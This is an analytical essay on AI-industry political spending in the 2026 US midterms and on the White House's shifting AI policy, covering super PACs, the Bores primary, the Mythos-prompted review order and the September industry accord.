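In 2026, people in the AI industry spent tens of millions of dollars to influence who sits in Congress, which partly determines whether and when the United States limits AI. Their main vehicle was Leading the Future, a super PAC whose donors were worried about state laws. The Next Web (2026) reports that AI companies and their backers want one national framework because they think fifty sets of rules would slow development and help China. The donors were not reacting to a ban, since the super PAC opened in August 2025, two months before the Statement on Superintelligence came out and a year before Sanders and Casar announced their bill.

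### Leading the Future

The founders announced $100 million to support friendly candidates in both parties and to campaign against politicians they thought would hold the industry back. According to Fortune (2025), they planned to follow David Sacks's position on regulation. The group's leaders are Zac Moffatt, a Republican digital strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a former Democratic aide who had also been a spokesman for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC.

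Fairshake, a crypto-industry super PAC, was the model for this spending. In 2024 it spent more than $40 million against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, who lost. His defeat could deter other politicians from opposing the crypto industry.

Leading the Future funds two super PACs: Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A non-profit affiliate, Build American AI, buys issue advertisements and doesn't have to name its donors. In October 2026 the network added Building the Future, which promotes data centres.

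The group claims much larger totals than outsiders can verify. It said its whole network had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (NOTUS, 2026), but its main committee reported to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that it had raised $50.3 million and spent $11 million between 15 August and 31 December. The larger figure includes the non-profit side and may include pledges. The group also spoke of $140 million in commitments, but according to a tracker run by Citation Needed, its three established super PACs had taken in only $80.8 million by autumn 2026.

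The main committee had raised $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026), which uses FEC data, and four donors gave more than 99 percent of it. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. The next donor on the list, the AI search company Perplexity, gave $100,000.

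Build American AI argues about AI more directly than the rest of the network. Its head is Nathan Leamer, who criticized Sanders's livestream. It has run advertisements asking Congress for a national standard and has also paid to promote the China argument. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes marketing agencies offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting Chinese AI as a threat to Americans. They approached Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers paid influencers, and she wrote about the campaign for WIRED. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, found that the group was also paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to smear the industry's critics. Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had done this without its knowledge and that it had ended the arrangement.

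The China argument is one of the better arguments against a unilateral pause. Paid videos don't affect its merit, but they make it harder to tell how many people believe it.

The source of this money is also unclear. In May 2026 Leamer told a reporter that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them", according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Leading the Future and OpenAI both deny that OpenAI gave anything. Leamer also said that Leading the Future funds his group, so he may have been thinking of Brockman's donation. The non-profit keeps its donors private, so outsiders cannot settle the matter. OpenAI acknowledges that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, gave advice when the super PAC was starting, but says he has no current role.

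### Andreessen Horowitz's $116 million

Andreessen Horowitz gave to much more than AI politics. Americans for Financial Reform (2026), an advocacy group, cites a New York Times count of $115.5 million in donations, which made the firm the largest donor of the election cycle at that point. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, attribute $116 million to the firm's two founders and say most of it helped Republicans. Elon Musk later spent over $445 million.

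Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* puts the firm's gifts to Fairshake, a crypto super PAC, at $47.5 million. That is nearly as much as the $50 million for Leading the Future, the AI super PAC, which accounts for less than half of the firm's total. The remaining $18 million or so went to other recipients, including MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC.

Miller and colleagues credit Brockman and his wife with giving $50 million, but only half of that went to Leading the Future. The other $25 million was a separate gift to MAGA Inc., which The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman donates $25 million to Trump's MAGA Inc* dates to the second half of 2025.

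### The safety side's money

The largest opposing network is Public First, led by Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. It wants stricter oversight of AI and opposes a federal law that would override state laws. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that one of its organisations, Public First Action, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

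Anthropic restricted its contribution to policy education, so the $40 million can't simply be counted as campaign spending. But if Anthropic pays for the policy work, other donors can pay for the advertisements. Public First is no more transparent on this point than Build American AI.

Smaller groups spent on the same side. Guardrails Alliance started in June 2026 to counter Leading the Future. Chris Larsen, a crypto executive, funded You Can Push Back. AI workers and people with links to effective altruism backed DREAM NYC.

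Neither network campaigned on whether to ban superintelligence. They mainly disagree about pre-emption, which is whether a federal AI law should replace state laws or let states go further. Amodei, whose company is Public First's best-known backer, rejects a ban as firmly as Andreessen does. Much of the money on both sides therefore came from people who would fight the Ban Act.

### Alex Bores's primary

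In November 2025, Leading the Future chose its first big target, Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member running for Congress in a safely Democratic Manhattan district. Bores was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to report dangerous incidents. Bores (2026) recalls that the group first pledged to spend "millions" against him, then three weeks later said at least $10 million, and that its founders spoke publicly of making an example of him.

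The attack had little to do with AI. Bores worked from 2014 to 2019 at Palantir, a data company that has a contract with ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) reports that Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on one advertisement in December and $326,000 on a second in January. The second claimed that he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars "building and selling the tech for ICE". Bores replied that he had never worked on the ICE contract and had left Palantir because of it, and his lawyers demanded that Think Big withdraw the claim. City & State notes that the controversy over the contract began well before he left.

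Choosing ICE as the subject was awkward for the group because one of its backers, Joe Lonsdale, co-founded Palantir. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given only to the Republican arm. *The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning* (2026) quotes Vlasto as saying the group picked ICE because it would be "a potent issue" in a Democratic primary.

By June the attacks had shifted to money. When a televised debate broke for commercials, three of the five ads were about Bores. In its ad, Think Big said that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him, according to Fortune (2026). The other two ads supported him, and one used a robotic voice that introduced itself as the AI super PAC sent to destroy him. That ad was about who was paying for the attacks and, like Think Big's, didn't explain what his law would do.

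None of the attack advertisements in these accounts argued that the RAISE Act was a bad law. Vlasto did make that argument to journalists, saying Bores wanted to hand oversight of AI to "Albany bureaucrats" to please his doomer supporters. The group evidently didn't expect this argument to persuade Manhattan Democrats.

Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, by about 39 percent to 35. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him and that safety groups spent more than $19 million for him, including over $13 million from the Public First network. Lasher had at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, which brings the two sides' totals close to level. The governor and Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, also endorsed Lasher.

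The effect of the $8 million is unclear. Bores's chance of winning on Kalshi, a betting market, was 10 percent when Leading the Future entered the race and 31 percent on the day before the vote. The attacks brought him national attention and most of the money spent in his defence. But the four-point margin was small enough that the advertisements could have decided the result.

Lasher's win also did not give the industry an obvious ally. He supports a national moratorium on building data centres, the kind of measure Leading the Future campaigns against, and he said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies" interested in his seat.

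### Brockman's second $25 million

Leading the Future had said that the Brockmans would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026. It told the New York Times in February that the second half would arrive by the end of March. That money never came, and the Times reported on 30 September that the couple had no plans to give it.

*Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Slack message in which Brockman told OpenAI's staff of the decision in June. He wrote that he felt terrible about how the super PAC kept reflecting on the company and had become "so much of a distraction for people here". *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) quotes more of the message, including his remark that he had been thinking hard about "how to turn the ship on it".

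He gave no sign that he had changed his mind about regulation. He cited the effect on his colleagues as his reason, and he qualified his decision with "at this time", so he could give again. He had told an interviewer in May that he disagreed with some of the group's spending, and in 2025 he had written that being pro-AI did not mean being against regulation.

The pressure came largely from inside the company. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, traces part of the dispute through internal Slack messages. Employees pressed Lehane about the super PAC at a tense meeting in May. On 1 June OpenAI published a post saying that no outside political group spoke for it. Brockman's message followed ten days later, so he had decided before Bores lost. However, NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* places the staff revolt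 after the primary. In July a group of OpenAI employees said they would give more than $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance.

Ron Conway, an investor and the group's only named Democratic funder, followed in mid-October, saying through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. By then more than a hundred Democratic campaign staffers had signed a letter asking their party's leaders to refuse the group's money.

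OpenAI is still involved in politics. Yildirim reports that it is backing a new group, the American Infrastructure Alliance, which will work with local politicians on standards for data centres and try to prevent moratoriums.

### November 2026

Both networks could claim success in the midterm elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Position on state AI laws | Replace them with one national framework | Leave states free to act |
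| Best-known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, the Brockmans | Anthropic |
| Spending in the 2026 cycle | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected, out of those it backed | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's 85 percent success rate is less impressive than it looks, because it put most of its money behind candidates who were already likely to win. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to a WIRED report summarised in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. It focused on the primaries, where a little-known candidate gains more from advertising, and UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* puts its spending there at $27.4 million. Almost a third of that went to the campaign against Bores. An analysis by The Intercept, cited by HR NEWS, found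 that the two big AI networks devoted only 5 percent of their direct spending to contested general-election races.

The exception was South Carolina, where American Mission and Building the Future spent about $4.8 million, by Miller and colleagues' count, trying to keep Republican Senator Darline Graham in her seat. Trump had won the state by 18 points, but Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who promised more protection for children online.

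Public First backed Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had each written a state AI law, and both won seats in the House. Several of the Republicans it backed lost. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown, whom Fairshake had helped defeat two years earlier as a warning to other politicians, returned to the Senate partly by campaigning on unease about data centres.

In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said that AI would harm society more than help it. Exit polling also found that 56 percent considered AI and data centres "crucial" or a major factor in their vote, which suggests that the subject mattered more on election day than autumn polls had indicated. But Democrats did well almost everywhere that year, and data centres also raise worries about electricity bills, so Graham's defeat is very weak evidence of what South Carolinians think of superintelligence.

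Winning candidates don't necessarily vote as their donors would like. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its top beneficiaries in the House, wants federal guardrails for AI.

It doesn't need many loyal allies, however. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election that an AI law needs 60 votes in the Senate. Opponents of the Ban Act therefore need only 41 senators to block it, and these could include senators who have never heard an argument about superintelligence but don't want to make an enemy of a rich industry.

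### What the donors stand to lose

Andreessen Horowitz owns a stake in OpenAI and joined the first funding round of Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence in 2024. A ban would therefore wipe out the firm's investment in Safe Superintelligence and block much of what it hopes OpenAI will one day sell. The Ban Act's pause could also hurt start-ups that were counting on better models for their products.

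Political spending on this scale can be a good investment. Suppose an investor owns AI shares worth $5 billion and expects a certain law to cut their value by a tenth. The law would cost that investor $500 million, so $50 million spent against it pays for itself if it lowers the chance of passage by more than ten percentage points. With $20 billion in shares, the threshold would be two and a half points. An investor could therefore spend that money without caring about the future of humanity. Someone who believes, as Andreessen says he does, that slowing AI will lead to deaths could spend it too. A donation shows how much the donor wants a result, but the donor's motive has to be established from other evidence.

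David Sacks's holdings have attracted more attention than any other official's. In November 2025 the New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his financial disclosures and judged that at least 449 were in companies with ties to AI. Sacks called the report the work of a "hoax factory". His spokeswoman said that he had followed the ethics rules for part-time government employees and that the claim of a conflict of interest was false. He had sold some large stakes and held ethics waivers for his government work.

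The number of his AI-linked holdings is a poor measure of how much he stood to gain, because a tiny share held through a fund counts the same as a large one, and by 2025 a great many software companies had some tie to AI. It matters more whether his advice would have raised the value of the holdings he kept. His opposition to an approval queue plainly might have, but his indifference to superintelligence is harder to explain by his portfolio.

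Anthropic has interests of its own, since the rules it supports could burden competitors as well as itself. Self-interest explains employees' donations least well. Staff at AI companies gave Bores more than $450,000 directly, though many of them presumably own shares that strict regulation could make less valuable. This is fairly good evidence that their support was sincere, but they could still be wrong about AI, and some of Anthropic's staff may have expected the rules to hurt OpenAI more.

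Election results are an even worse guide to the merits of a policy than donations are. A Manhattan Democrat who abandoned Bores over Palantir and ICE was not expressing a view on whether AI developers should report dangerous incidents. AI groups spent $27 million on that contest, but hardly any of the advertising they bought would have helped a voter decide whether the RAISE Act was a good law, let alone whether Congress should ban superintelligence.

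## How the White House took up the objections

Industry donors needed elections to gain influence in Congress, but the White House had adopted most of their arguments before they opened their AI super PAC, Leading the Future, in August 2025. Vice President JD Vance based a speech on those arguments that February, eight months before the Statement on Superintelligence, though he was responding to European regulators rather than campaigners for a ban.

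### Vance in Paris

Vance spoke on 11 February at an international AI summit in Paris. The summit series had begun in 2023 as a conference on AI safety, but Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", according to The Spectator's transcript. He added that nobody would win the future of AI "by hand-wringing about safety". Adamson and Madhani (2025), in *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*, described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

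Vance relied mainly on the promise of growth and the charge of regulatory capture. He compared AI with the steam engine, and Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup* (2025) quotes his warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety rules, he said, people should ask whether the rules would benefit them or the incumbent. Marc Andreessen had made the same point in 2023 with his argument about "bootleggers". Vance's remark closest to the subject of a ban, reported in Marketing AI Institute's *JD Vance's AI Speech in Europe*, was that restricting AI now would favour incumbents and paralyse the technology. He didn't explain why limiting development would favour the companies that do most of it.

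*Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, praised Vance for rejecting the precautionary principle, the idea that people should show that something new is safe before they go ahead with it. Vance had thus rejected the principle that the Statement's signatories would later apply to superintelligence.

Vance also said that AI "will never replace human beings". That is hard to reconcile with a machine that outperforms everyone at nearly all mental work, but he said it to reassure workers and gave no technical grounds.

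### The Action Plan and the states

Trump ordered a national plan for AI in January 2025, and the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July. It relies above all on the race argument. In his foreword, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. *America's AI Action Plan* adds that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". Its signatories were Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; Marco Rubio, his national security adviser; and David Sacks, his "Special Advisor for AI and Crypto", whom newspapers called the AI czar.

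Trump presented the plan at a summit whose hosts, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*, included the All-In podcast. Sacks, who had signed the plan, is one of the podcast's presenters, so his own show helped launch it. But Dean Ball was the main staff drafter, and the plan reflects concern about some dangers of AI, since it provides for government testing of advanced models for national security risks.

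On state laws, the AI Action Plan says that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", as IAPP's *White House unveils AI Action Plan* reports. The White House wanted to keep federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" rules, while leaving alone "prudent laws" that did not restrict innovation too much. The phrase "at this early stage" implies that regulation is premature, an argument Sacks made at length the following month.

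The administration turned to funding because it had just lost in Congress. Earlier in July the Senate had removed a moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's large tax and spending bill, after Senator Ted Cruz failed to negotiate a compromise, according to Construction Dive. In December 2025 Trump tried again with an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He argued that fifty sets of rules burden start-ups and hold America back in its race with adversaries. Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the task force on 9 January 2026.

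An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which only Congress or a court can override. A court needs a legal ground, such as a conflict with federal law, and such conflicts are hard to find when Congress has passed so little on AI. The fear of regulatory capture also counts against the administration's side, since the biggest donors to Leading the Future wanted the same override that Trump did.

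### The order Trump wouldn't sign

In the spring of 2026 the administration began to move away from this position. Anthropic had built Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Officials learned of it in February, and by its release in April they feared for power grids, banks and other critical systems, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*, which draws on Politico's reporting. They drafted an order that would have asked companies to let the government examine their strongest models for up to 90 days. One official said all the companies had agreed to comply.

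Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May. Hours beforehand he refused, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Sacks had phoned him. In March, Sacks had left the office he held when he signed the Action Plan, and he was now co-chair of Trump's council of science and technology advisers, which can recommend policy but not make it. Andreessen and Mark Zuckerberg also sit on the council.

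According to *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), Sacks and industry leaders argued that three months was an eternity in AI and that the review could slow American laboratories while China raced ahead. This argument is weaker than it sounds because the review would have delayed the release of models, not research. A company could have used its model to build the next one while the government was still examining it. The delay would have cost companies some revenue and kept American customers waiting, but it would have shortened the American lead in capability by much less than 90 days.

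Trump signed a revised order privately on 2 June. The main change was a cut in the review period from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had asked for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly Vance's counsel, thought that Sacks had "won the battle" over the date but "lost the war", because Trump signed practically the same document twelve days later. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order "a marked change" from Trump's largely hands-off approach.

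The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* partly supports both of them. Section 3 lets the director of the National Security Agency use classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". Companies may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to "trusted partners", such as firms that protect critical infrastructure. The public gets the model after that, so the total wait could exceed 30 days.

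But everything in that section is optional. Section 3(c) denies officials any authority under it to create "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This stops an agency from turning the order into the approval queue that Sacks feared, but would not stop Congress from passing a licensing law. The tests cover only cyberattacks, so a model that could help design a pathogen, or that tried to escape its makers' control, would fall outside the order unless it was also good at hacking.

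### Wiles, Bessent and Sacks

The refusal in May angered people who outranked Sacks. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent began meeting other worried officials almost daily, and they persuaded Trump to sign the June version, according to The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, later joined them in pressing for more oversight. Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026) also reports that by September the meetings had gone on for months. Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, noted that the administration was urging the rest of the world to follow its lead on AI while struggling with these divisions.

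The dispute involved more than accelerationists and doomers. In May, Politico's sources had put Wiles and Bessent in the middle. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his under secretary Emil Michael were more cautious, because they feared that lax rules would let rivals obtain or exploit American AI. Sacks wanted few rules so that America would stay ahead of China, and Hegseth wanted more for much the same reason. Because rivalry with China was an argument for both positions, it cannot explain the policy that Trump chose.

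The journalist Robert Wright said on Shapira's podcast that a well-placed source had told him Sacks was "pushed out" as AI czar, partly because Wiles disliked how he intruded on an orderly policy process. This is hearsay from one unnamed person. Even if it is true, losing the post did little to reduce Sacks's influence, which came from being able to phone the president.

He and his allies had more success against the industry-funded regulator that officials were considering in July, which Sacks called a "DMV for AI". Trump decided against it on the advice of Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, according to The Daily Beast. This mattered much more than shortening a voluntary review, because a permanent regulator could have developed tests, hired experts and acquired more powers over time.

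### "The only control or 'guardrails'"

Amodei's essay on pacing came out on 12 September 2026. Two days later Trump, who had already called warnings about AI a "HOAX", wrote that "the only control or ‘guardrails’ that AI needs" was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Basu describes Trump telephoning Huang during a live interview at the All-In Summit, where the audience cheered as he dismissed fears of catastrophe.

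The two posts rest on different ideas. The first calls the warnings a hoax, which is the charge of doomerism, and if that were true, AI would need no guardrails. The second concedes that AI needs some control but gives all of it to one man. Accelerationists who fear a powerful enforcer should find that more worrying than an agency, which has to follow published procedures and answer to courts. Within a week, Trump had departed from his own advice by announcing that he would appoint a new AI czar.

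### The accord of 29 September

Trump then invited industry leaders to the White House. Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg of Meta, Huang of Nvidia, Amodei of Anthropic, Musk of xAI and Greg Brockman of OpenAI signed a one-page document with him, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The document is formally titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but the White House calls it the Accord on Super Intelligence.

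The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's four "layers". Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and make sure they don't hack into systems "in unintended ways". An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will also assess it. An independent board committee will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any faults. The companies will also meet to agree on standards.

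The table compares the accord with the two versions of the earlier order. BGR found only two notable differences between the May draft and the signed text, so the first two columns are mostly the same.

| | May draft | June order | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines the model | The government | The government | An outside auditor or evaluator |
| Time allowed | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days | No fixed period |
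| Main dangers | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking |
| Who decides which models count | Director of the NSA | Director of the NSA | Nobody outside the companies |
| Compulsory | No | No | No |

The accord covers more dangers than the order but gives the government less to do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, so two companies could pass very different tests. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that the White House seemed to have reversed direction since June, moving towards what Trump called "self-policing".

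The accord sets no penalty for companies that break their promises. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it as "morally binding". A company that falsely told its customers it had passed an audit might break the law against deceiving consumers, but it could legally drop the audits. The signatories wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, which is a weak commitment but goes further than Sacks had.

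Accelerationists were nonetheless pleased. Yaël Ossowski of the Consumer Choice Center wrote in Townhall that "Anthropic and OpenAI didn't get their slowdown, and that's what matters". He is right about the outcome, since no signatory agreed to slow down. The accord included only one part of Amodei's pacing plan, a looser version of the outside evaluators, whom Anthropic had already promised to admit. In effect, the companies accepted the terms of Sacks's September post, in which he had told them to police themselves and ask the government for nothing.

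Ossowski's evidence for public support does not fit his conclusion. He cites a Pew survey in which 67 percent of Americans did not trust the government to regulate AI, but 60 percent did not trust the companies either, and under the accord the public has to rely on the companies.

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance, who also spoke that day, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. He had said much the same in Paris.

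Trump's order renaming AI in official documents, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", also dates from 29 September. It gave officials 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a federal definition of the new term. If they decide it covers all AI, a bill to ban superintelligence will sound like a bill to ban chatbots. The order's stated purpose was to capture the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities", and there is no evidence that anyone had the Ban Act in mind. But the new name makes it awkward for officials to argue that superintelligence is too remote to worry about, since the president has declared that its era has begun.

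### Clayton's task force

On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, as the new czar, leading a "Super Intelligence Force" drawn from several agencies. Clayton was not an accelerationist from Sacks's circle, although Chamath Palihapitiya, another All-In presenter, had been among the rumoured candidates. The force's members are to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton must prepare "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", as quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*. His first report, on both risks and opportunities, is due within 120 days, by 1 February 2027.

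Clayton's mandate also includes keeping America the world leader in the technology, so his appointment did not reverse Trump's policy. But it put an official whose main job is to assess threats in charge of coordinating that policy. Sacks remained an adviser with no department or staff of his own to carry out policy.

The Justice Department followed with a task force of its own. According to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), its founding memo, dated 13 October and made public on 5 November, lists the threats as foreign states, international criminals and fraudsters who misuse AI, but not systems that escape their makers' control. The task force also takes over the work of Bondi's task force, and its staff will advise on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". The administration was still trying to override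 state laws while it built up its capacity to deal with threats.

In November Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" with Xi Jinping, which was very different from his September posts. The midterms had weakened his position. Democrats won at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats, according to the incomplete count in Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*. Novak expects that from January they will investigate the companies' dealings with Trump, which would give executives a reason to keep more distance from him.

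### What the arguments changed

Trump would probably have resisted regulating AI without any help from accelerationists. He revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and he has also cut rules in industries that have nothing to do with superintelligence. He has ordinary economic reasons to protect the boom too, since he wants growth before an election and Ossowski puts this year's capital spending on data centres at $700 billion. Economic concerns did not always favour the accelerationists, though. Some of his officials privately worried that AI itself might destabilise the economy, according to a New York Times report summarised in Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026).

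The disputes of 2026 are better evidence of what the arguments achieved, because the wish for growth and the rivalry with China were the same before and after each decision. In May, one phone call delayed an order by twelve days and shortened a voluntary review by 60 days. In September, advice from Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang seems to have stopped a regulator that Wiles, the chief of staff, and Bessent, the treasury secretary, might otherwise have won. The second result was important, but it is hard to credit to the arguments alone. The three executives were advising on a regulator that would have supervised their own companies or their customers, and they could reach the president whenever they wanted. White House spokesman Kush Desai defended this "open line of communication with tech leaders" to Basu as a major reason for America's lead. Access alone may not explain the result either, because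 Wiles and Bessent could also reach Trump.

Events moved policy the other way. The June order followed the release of Mythos, and the accord came after the attack on Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation. Voters probably mattered too. Wright suggested on the podcast that the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, which became public the day after the accord, would let Republican candidates claim to be acting on AI and would then come to nothing. He was guessing, but reasonably, given the timing before the midterms.

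Officials argued over whether a voluntary review should last 30 days or 90 and whether the industry should pay for its own regulator. None of this brought a ban closer, and it hardly tested the objections to one. Even if Wiles and Bessent had won both arguments, American companies would still have been free to build superintelligence.
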